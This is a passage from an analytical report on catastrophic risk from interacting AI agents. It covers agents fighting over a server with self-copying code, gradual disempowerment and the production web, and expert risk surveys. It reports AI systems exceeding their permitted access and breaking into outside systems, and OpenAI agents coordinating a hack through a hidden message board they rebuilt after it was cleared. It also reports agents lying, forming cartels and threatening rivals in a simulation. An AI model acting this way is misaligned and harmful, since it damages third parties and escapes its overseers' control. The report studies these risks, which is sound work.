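NotPetya also reached hospitals. According to a 2020 American indictment of six Russian officers, the Heritage Valley hospitals in Pennsylvania lost important computer systems, including those for radiology and surgery, for about a week. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that the malware hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv. Nobody appears to have documented a death from the attack, though delayed treatment can do harm that is hard to trace.

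The total cost was ten times California's threshold of $1 billion. A similar attack caused by AI agents would probably fit California's definition of a catastrophe better than any of the financial or power failures would. It would have a single starting point, and a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight is among the kinds of conduct the law covers. Ruined computers and data are damaged property, so the attack would pass the threshold even if they made up just over a tenth of its cost and the rest was lost business.

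OpenAI's threshold is much higher, at least $200 billion. A 2019 study backed by the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that malware spreading worldwide by email could cost between $85 billion and $193 billion, just short of that threshold even at the top of the range.

### From one server to many

The Claude agents' fight stayed small mainly because they had only one server to fight over, and nobody depended on it. In real use, agents can have much wider access, sometimes by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to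 coordinate with other agents, so the incidents are evidence about the access agents can have, not about fights between them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem after deliberately allowing internet access. Mythos 5 took unapproved actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

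Wide access could make a fight between agents dangerous even if no code spread by itself. Suppose two contractors' agents both administer the computers of 300 hospitals, and their instructions require different security software. If each agent removes the other's software and then locks the other out, they could disable all 300 hospitals using only the permissions they already have. The CrowdStrike update similarly did its damage through access that the computers' owners had granted. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of the risks from AI agents, warns that greater access can turn small conceptual mistakes into irreversible actions.

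To spread as NotPetya did, agents would also have to break into computers they hadn't been given access to. The Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment didn't need to, because they already had extensive rights on the server. But the search for security flaws shows that groups of agents can find the weaknesses they would need to exploit, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems.

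In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how a group of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face through a hidden message board. They shared ways of breaking in, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson is unsure how much the group caused its members to misbehave, because agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Still, the incident shows that agents in a test can act together to cause problems outside it.

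The faster code spreads, the less people can do about it. Suppose an infection starts on one computer and staff need half an hour to react. They face eight infected computers if the number doubles every ten minutes, and more than 32,000 if it doubles every two. Greenberg reported that NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

A developer could switch off most of the agents in such a fight, but any self-copying code the agents had already released would keep running. The developer would also have to notice the problem first. OpenAI once cleared the hidden message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. In another episode that Mowshowitz recounts from the August Risk Report, unmonitored agents at Anthropic had access to a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because an agent deleted other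 people's jobs, apparently by accident. They might have taken longer to notice an agent that did less visible damage.

Recovery from such an attack can be slow but is usually possible. Maersk's chairman said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and that the company still handled about 80% of its usual volume, largely by hand. A company that had given the same work to agents might have fewer people who knew how to do it.

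### What the experiment can and can't establish

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, which is enough to show that the models really differ. The main limitation is that every run used the same artificial situation, which Anthropic designed to produce a conflict. A company could avoid many such fights by telling agents about one another or by letting only one agent change the server at a time. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test, but it doesn't describe the original case or estimate how common such clashes are.

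The agents in each run were also copies of the same model, which may have made it easier for them to understand one another and agree on a truce. Payne's wargames suggest that a model can behave quite differently against a rival developer's model, and agents from different companies are likely to meet often in practice.

Even at Mythos 5's 98% truce rate, a million clashes like this a year would leave 20,000 unresolved. Nearly all of those would probably be trivial, but the danger would come from the few in which the agents controlled something important.

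Anthropic has seen agents given ordinary tasks come to treat one another as enemies and write self-copying code as a result. How much harm this could cause is still speculative, because nobody has seen such a fight spread beyond the computers where it began. To do as much damage as NotPetya, the agents would need either very broad access or the ability to break into strangers' computers, and some reason to go that far. Anderson argues that groups of agents will tend to form around more ambitious goals, which are harder to achieve alone, but the group that attacked Hugging Face was only trying to get the answers to its test.

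Anthropic chooses threat models partly by how much damage they could do, so it could accept these results and still leave out fights between agents. It would find it harder to argue that such fights can't be tested for, because it has just tested for them and found large differences between its own models. Multi-agent tests are still rare. Anderson found only two sets of them in the system cards that developers publish with new models, and one of the two simulates competing vending-machine businesses.

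In that simulation, Claude agents lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. A developer can therefore make its agents more aggressive by trying to protect them from other agents, and may not find out unless it tests them together.

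## Catastrophe by accumulation, without a single incident

Some very large harms don't begin on a particular day, unlike a blackout, a bank run or a fight over a server. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, though hardly any single crash would count as a catastrophe. Diffuse harm can therefore far exceed OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, which doesn't require the deaths to come from one event.

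Several researchers argue that AI could gradually leave people unable to steer the economies and governments they depend on. This would be a catastrophe only if the loss of control were severe and people who noticed it could not reverse it.

### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web", a network of AI-run companies that trade mainly with one another:

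1. Competing technology firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies close deals faster, so they increasingly deal with each other. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing eventually supply all of one another's needs.
3. Software and robots replace the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
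4. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need for an audit.
5. People enjoy plentiful, cheap goods, so nobody can easily prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.
6. People finally agree that the companies have the wrong goals, but by then they rely on them for basic needs and can't shut them down.
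7. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with some of the roles changed. In one version, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step, so fixing or shutting down one AI system would not stop it.

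The least convincing part of Critch's story is that companies go from making what customers want to destroying those customers' farmland. Shareholders need to eat, so if each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, many companies would pay to protect food and water. Critch partly answers this objection by making the companies' real objectives an opaque result of training, so the story assumes AI that is at least slightly misaligned.

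Competition could make a slight misalignment matter more. If two agents can agree on a contract in a minute but a board takes a day to approve one, a rival that skips approval could close 1,440 contracts that day. To stay in business, a board might give up its checks one by one, and so lose chances to notice that the agents' aims had drifted from its own.

### Institutions that no longer need people

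*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. People have some direct control through voting and consumer choice, but institutions also depend on their work, and so have to keep them alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. If AI did the work instead, the influence people get from being needed would weaken, and voting and consumer choice might weaken with it.

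In the United States, about 60% of output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make those things. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Workers might also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up their replacement.

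Culture has a different safeguard, because a belief that badly harms the people who hold it tends to disappear when their community fails. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on without people, a very harmful belief could outlast the communities it ruined.

States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and equipped with automated security forces would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still taxes wages heavily. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but it doesn't show that they would survive if the state no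 longer needed its citizens.

Attempts to fix one of these systems could weaken another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely for that income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in how society develops. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. The argument for relative disempowerment is stronger because it doesn't assume that people lose access to necessities such as food.

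### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The institutions in those accounts may keep running smoothly, whereas *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a society that becomes fragile. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. The paper distinguishes this from a decisive catastrophe, which comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the resources it needs for its goal.

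Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have destroyed trust, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

The build-up could matter even if nobody felt it, because it could raise the chance that a later shock causes collapse. Suppose that a shock ten times as large is ten times as rare, and that society can withstand all shocks below a size that has a 0.1% chance of being reached each year. If society became able to withstand only shocks a tenth as large, the annual chance of collapse would rise to 1%. Over a century, the chance would rise from about 10% to 63%.

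Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic.

### What requires agents to interact

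Much of this argument is about automation in general. The table shows which parts would still apply if AI systems dealt only with people and never with one another.

| Part of the argument | Possible without interaction between AI systems? |
|---|---|
| Workers lose wages and bargaining power | Yes |
| Governments depend less on taxpayers and soldiers | Yes |
| People lose skills they no longer practise | Yes |
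| AI systems pass on ideas without a human audience | No |
| Automated companies supply one another and stop needing human customers | No |
| A shock spreads from one weakened system to others | Yes, but interaction could make it faster |

Most of gradual disempowerment isn't interaction risk in the sense used here, because a thousand AI systems can each replace a worker without affecting one another. Kulveit and colleagues say the process needs no deliberate action by AI systems, only people and institutions following their own incentives. However, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk because no single agent or event causes it.

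The production web is a case of harm from interaction, at least once the companies mainly trade with each other. Interaction probably has its largest effect on whether people can reverse the change. A person who takes part in a transaction can ask a question, keep a record or refuse. When agents deal directly with each other, people lose those opportunities.

### Whether people would correct it in time

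The most obvious objection is that slow harm gives people time to respond. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, says that people will understand the problem much better once it starts and can use AI to help solve it. People would also still own the companies, so profits would go to human shareholders even if nobody earned a wage, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned.

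According to the critique, it is also unclear how the process could disempower the people at the top. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would learn of the danger and have strong reasons to cooperate. On this view, it is more likely that a small elite ends up with most of the power, or that badly misaligned AI seizes it.

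Owning capital probably protects people better against poverty than against loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Many of those families stayed rich for generations. Most people also own little capital, so if only a small elite kept its influence, billions of people would be left without any.

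*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for modelling feedback that worsens the problem but not feedback that slows it. People organise against technologies that threaten them, as English textile workers did in 1811 and American screenwriters in 2023. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States, which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

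This is a fair criticism, but resistance doesn't always work. The textile workers' machine-breaking had little lasting effect. Jedlička also expects serious social conflict, which could itself be a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and fear that automated surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

Competition may also make correction more expensive the longer people wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-run companies start with 1% of the economy and grow by 20% a year while all others grow by 2%. Their share would be 5% after ten years, 21% after 20 and 57% after 30. If voters would accept losing at most a tenth of the economy to shut these companies down, their last chance would come after about 15 years, when people would still run 90% of the economy and few voters would see an emergency.

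Instead of shutting the companies down, a government could tax them enough to slow their growth to 2%, which would hold their share steady at far less cost. But a country that acted alone might lose business to its rivals, so Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to work poorly without international agreement.

Governments have had mixed success in controlling harms that accumulate. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the layer is slowly recovering. Carbon dioxide, which Kasirzadeh uses as a comparison, has been much harder to control. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but emissions kept rising for decades. A few companies made most chlorofluorocarbons and could develop substitutes, whereas almost every business burned fossil fuels. Advanced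 AI has few producers, as chlorofluorocarbons did, but restricting it would require many businesses to give up something useful.

Politicians may also be occupied with more urgent problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments rush to help visibly collapsing industries while people's economic role shrinks unnoticed. The scenario is not a finding, but it explains how a government could spend years responding to AI's effects and still overlook the main one, the decline in people's economic role.

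### Attempts to model and measure it

Researchers have measured at least one of the mechanisms on a small scale. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of experienced doctors who used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the colon. When the doctors worked without it again, their detection rate was 21% lower than before.

Park and colleagues built a model of this kind of skill loss. If *H* is human skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of work that people delegate to AI, skill changes at the rate

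α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part is learning, which requires practice and is faster for people who already have some skill, and the second is forgetting. People delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when other people delegate.

In the paper's simulations, average skill was above 0.8 when AI was below 80% of expert human ability. It collapsed once AI reached about 85%, and was only 0.16 when AI reached 90%. By the paper's measure, GPT-4 had already passed 85% in March 2023.

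Fitting the model is easier than testing it. Park and colleagues set its forgetting rate to match a single result in each of four fields, but any similar curve could have been made to match those results. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but they used internet adoption to represent delegation, so the close fit is weak evidence about AI.

The losses may also be more reversible than Park and colleagues suggest. They estimate that recovering from near-total skill loss would take roughly 100/α, far longer than institutions plan for. But by their equation, if people stopped delegating completely, skill would rise from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α, around 20 times sooner, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Getting people to stop delegating is the harder problem, because they have little reason to while AI does the job better. In the simulations,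 keeping a fifth of tasks free of AI left people with 92% more skill.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) acknowledge that no measure of the loss of human control is widely accepted. They propose tracking which groups can settle a decision by agreeing among themselves. For example, any three members of a five-person board can win a vote, so there are ten possible winning trios. If an AI agent takes one seat, only four trios consist entirely of people. If agents take two seats, only one trio does, although people still hold a majority.

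Their measures also cover AI systems that decide which options people see. If an agent chooses the three proposals that an all-human board votes on, the board has less control than it appears to.

Measuring how much people use AI wouldn't show whether they were losing control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code may be more powerful as a result. It suggests giving human reviewers some AI decisions that they should reject and counting how many they approve.

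Experiments with groups of agents have so far shown little sign of a self-sufficient economy. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), 100 agents ran a simulated town based on part of Pokhara, Nepal, for up to 26 simulated weeks. When tourist demand rose twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, but wages hardly changed and the agents repriced only 0.3% of menu items. Agents that received a cash gift kept almost 97% of it.

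Money mostly stopped circulating in this simulated town, and a production web can't sustain itself without that circulation. But these agents were playing townspeople, and competition between real companies would eliminate agents that never adjusted a price. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents with scarce resources and no economic instructions began to produce, trade and negotiate. Trade between agents therefore seems easy to start, but nobody has shown that it can grow into an economy that doesn't need people.

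### Two kinds of irreversibility

Unlike a nuclear strike, which is irreversible because it kills people at once, the production web would become irreversible because people would have years of warning but lose the means to act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a company that lets AI set its prices isn't permanently disempowered if it could take the job back tomorrow.

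Gradual loss is easier to prevent than a sudden strike because people have many chances to intervene, but it is harder to recognise. A society that can still change course may look the same as one that no longer can. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital could do this by scheduling its patients without AI for one day every few months. If the drill failed, the hospital would learn of the problem while it still had time to retrain staff.

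OpenAI's "irremediable" criterion fits gradual loss fairly well. In one version of Critch's story, governments have no feasible remedy because they could stop the companies only by fighting a civil war. The severity threshold is a bigger obstacle, because relative disempowerment might kill nobody and accompany an economic boom, so it would count as zero on a scale of deaths and dollars. Absolute disempowerment would easily exceed the threshold, but the case for it is weaker. Both are also hard to measure, because the outcome depends on laws, ownership and competition as well as a model's capabilities.

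The phrase "fundamental destabilization of global systems" in Anthropic's definition fits Kasirzadeh's scenario better than the one described by Kulveit and colleagues, in which institutions could be stable while ignoring human interests. But the definition also includes existential threats, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that permanent disempowerment is one. Gradual harm could therefore qualify, although Anthropic's preference for likely and historically plausible threats may still exclude it.

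A single-incident rule, like California's, would mostly miss this kind of harm. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the cyberattack could qualify as an incident, but the law would not count the years of earlier damage that made recovery impossible. The production web has no obvious incident. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be a decisive moment, "the point where we failed". For the production web, that might be the last day people could have shut the companies down, but people might not die or lose property that day, and nobody would know when it was.

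California's list of conduct would also exclude most of the process. AI-run companies might be evading human control if they defended their facilities against a shutdown, but not if they kept running because people needed their products. The European Code of Practice fits better because it mentions changes that are extraordinarily difficult to undo.

Developers could look for early signs without settling any of these definitions. They could record what share of their agents' transactions are with other agents, and how many of those a person approved. If the share rose for several years while human approvals fell, that would be some of the first direct evidence that a production web was forming.

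## How experts rate likelihood and severity

Interactions between AI agents have not yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers have to ask experts for estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. One was "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict, collusion, cascading failures and other harm from interactions between agents.

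### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This is meant to clear up misunderstandings and stop senior people from dominating. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

Experts judged severity only for risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks.

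For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a future in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy, and this table shows three of those kinds.

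| Level | People | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption |
| Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A power cut across a city |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power |
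| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries without power |

The threshold for a catastrophe is much higher than OpenAI's for deaths but lower for financial losses. A disaster that killed 500,000 people would count only as "severe", while a loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic, even though it is half the smallest loss that would meet OpenAI's threshold.

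The survey also didn't require harm to come from a single incident. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Experts could therefore reasonably count harm that built up over many incidents.

MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* asked experts to use the highest severity level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. By that rule, the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was arguably a catastrophe because it left two countries without power, even though Spain had only about 167 excess deaths. A 5% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean at least 50,000 expected deaths if experts were imagining a disaster that killed a million people, or about eight if they were imagining a similar blackout.

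### Where multi-agent risks ranked

Saeri and colleagues show the chance of catastrophe from multi-agent risks on a chart but don't state it in their main text. With precautions, the average chance was at least 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five, which did not include multi-agent risks, so the figure for multi-agent risks was between 5% and 10%. Under business as usual, it was probably no higher than about 18%, because precautions lowered the chance most for four other risks, by 8 to 10 percentage points.

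| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Multi-agent risks (inferred) | About 5% to 18% | 5% to 10% |

AI misalignment is the category closest to what developers call loss of control. It includes AI systems that seek power or copy themselves to pursue their own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to deploy AI before it is safe.

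Experts thought that, with precautions, multi-agent risks were somewhat less likely to cause a catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks, and about as likely as misalignment. Multi-agent risks were not among the five risks that experts most often named as a top concern. Weapons and cyberattacks were named most often, by 26.8% of experts.

The survey's other main measure is less useful here. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* scores the five severity levels from 1 to 5 and averages them, weighted by probability. Dangerous capabilities scored 3.49 and false information 3.44, but the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for the first and 12.8% for the second. Each level represents roughly 100 times the financial damage of the one below, so a small difference in the average can hide a large difference in expected damage.

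### What the category includes

Experts disagreed about whether multi-agent risk is a separate danger. One called it "more a catalyst of other risks" and argued that ordinary controls would address much of it. For instance, safeguards on each deployed system could also stop groups of agents from carrying out joint cyberattacks. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to turn them off, much as in Critch's production web. A third worried less about the first very capable AI system than about many such systems coordinating faster than people could oversee them.

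These comments describe harms that could also fit other categories. A nuclear war between two states with AI advisers might count as a multi-agent risk, a use of weapons, or a result of competitive dynamics. Agents that fought over a server by releasing self-copying code might fall under the dangerous capabilities category, which includes self-proliferation. The production web overlaps with the loss of human agency category. An expert who put all of these harms in other categories would give multi-agent risks a low rating, even if they worried most about interactions between agents.

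The risks also overlap, so their ratings can't be added up. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but it would be far lower if experts were mostly picturing the same few disasters. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures because they never asked experts for the overall probability.

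### How far to trust the percentages

Experts on AI catastrophe have not been able to check their probabilities against outcomes the way weather forecasters can, by seeing whether it rains about 10% of the time when they forecast a 10% chance. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would allow a stated 10% to be 1%.

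The experts divided 100 points among five levels, and this format may have raised the figures for catastrophe. Psychologists have found that people tend to spread probability too evenly when they divide it among several options. An expert with no opinion might give each level 20 points, which is close to the highest average for catastrophe, 21.5%.

The lowest averages are also doubtful. Even with precautions, experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk, including harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale did not cover. Several experts said their answers on that topic reflected uncertainty about the question. If experts give at least 5% even when a question confuses them, the fact that multi-agent risks also reached 5% is weak evidence that the danger is real.

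Averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose 90 of the 109 experts on multi-agent risks put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other 19 put it at 60%. The average would be about 12%, even though more than four fifths of the experts thought catastrophe very unlikely. This example is invented, but Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes.

The later rounds may have made answers more alike without making them more accurate. After reading other people's comments, one expert changed a rating of how vulnerable schools and universities are to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly". The expert may have learned something from the comments, and gave sensible reasons for the change, such as the amount of private student data that several agents could combine. But people also move towards a group's view when the group is wrong. If the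 errors of 109 experts had an average correlation of 0.2, the group would be equivalent to only about five independent experts, by the formula that Kohli used for investment agents.

The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, and of the 826 whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, only 20% completed the survey.

The survey also didn't ask how much of each risk would exist without AI, so it can't show how much AI adds. When Slattery (2026) announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If not, Grilo suggested, experts might be blaming AI for dangers that it had become associated with but hadn't increased. The same doubt applies to financial crises and blackouts, which happened long before AI agents.

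### Official and collective assessments

Other assessments take interactions between agents seriously but mostly don't quantify the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting that May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing AI agents lists "multi-agent stability" among ten principles, which also include human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. The executive summary says practice is less mature for multi-agent systems than for some of the other topics, and gives no estimate of how likely or severe a failure would be.

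The research priorities in the Singapore Consensus roughly indicate where its contributors see the danger. The paper recommends monitoring groups of agents for coordinated cyberattacks, which is a concern about misuse. It also recommends testing groups of agents by deliberately trying to make them fail, but it lists this under the use of agents in the economy, where the stated problem is that unreliable agents hold back adoption. Neither recommendation implies that ordinary agents could cause a catastrophe by interacting.

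The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It has no separate chapter on interactions between agents and does not estimate the chance that such interactions will cause a catastrophe.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, studied these failures more closely. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They identify six ways in which a group can fail:

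- One agent's unreliable work spreads errors to the others.
- Agents misunderstand one another or get stuck in a conversational loop.
- Agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- Agents agree with one another's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what the others know or intend.
- Each agent pursues a reasonable goal, and the combined result is bad.

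Several of these have appeared in experiments, including Anthropic's test with the two job candidates.

Reid and colleagues discuss catastrophic risks only briefly. They don't rate how severe each failure would be, because that depends on where an organisation uses its agents. They also limit the analysis to agents that a single organisation controls. That excludes rival states' advisers, competing investment platforms and the production web, which together hold most of the potential for catastrophe. The brief discussion and the lack of severity ratings are therefore not evidence that the worst cases are mild.

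Research on interactions between agents consistently ranked high in *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey of research priorities. But the survey scored each topic by multiplying its importance by how tractable it seemed, so a moderately dangerous problem might outrank a more dangerous one that seemed less tractable.

### Whether the risk is still speculative

In the Delphi study, specialists gave a catastrophe caused by interacting AI agents odds similar to those for misalignment, if precautions are taken. Developers already plan for misalignment, so this weakens the claim that a catastrophe from interacting agents is too far-fetched to plan for. Many of the survey's biases affect both figures, so the comparison is probably more reliable than either percentage. A developer that dismisses the experts' view of interaction risk as guesswork should be equally sceptical of their view of misalignment,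 though it may have better evidence about misalignment from its own tests.

Even if the experts greatly overestimated the risk, it might still be worth preparing for. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, or about 0.1% a year if the experts were ten times too pessimistic. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages large dams, considers the case for action increasingly strong once a dam's chance of failing exceeds about 0.01% a year.

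But that comparison works only if the experts were rating something at least as bad as a dam failure, and the severity scale makes it hard to tell whether they were. Their ratings also don't answer the stronger version of the objection, that nobody can say exactly how a catastrophe would happen or which test would predict it. An experiment like Anthropic's, in which agents fought over a server, does more to answer that objection than a percentage can, because other researchers can repeat it and change the conditions.

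For nearly all 24 risks, the experts assigned high responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI as well as to governments and standards bodies. This is some evidence against leaving the risks from interacting agents entirely to regulators, although the experts didn't judge which precautions would work.

A narrower question would produce more useful estimates. Researchers could ask for the chance that, within a year, a failure involving agents from at least two developers kills 2,000 people who would have survived if humans had done the same work. They could ask superforecasters as well as AI specialists. They could also ask about smaller events, such as an interaction failure that costs a company $10 million. These would happen often enough for researchers to check whose forecasts are reliable.
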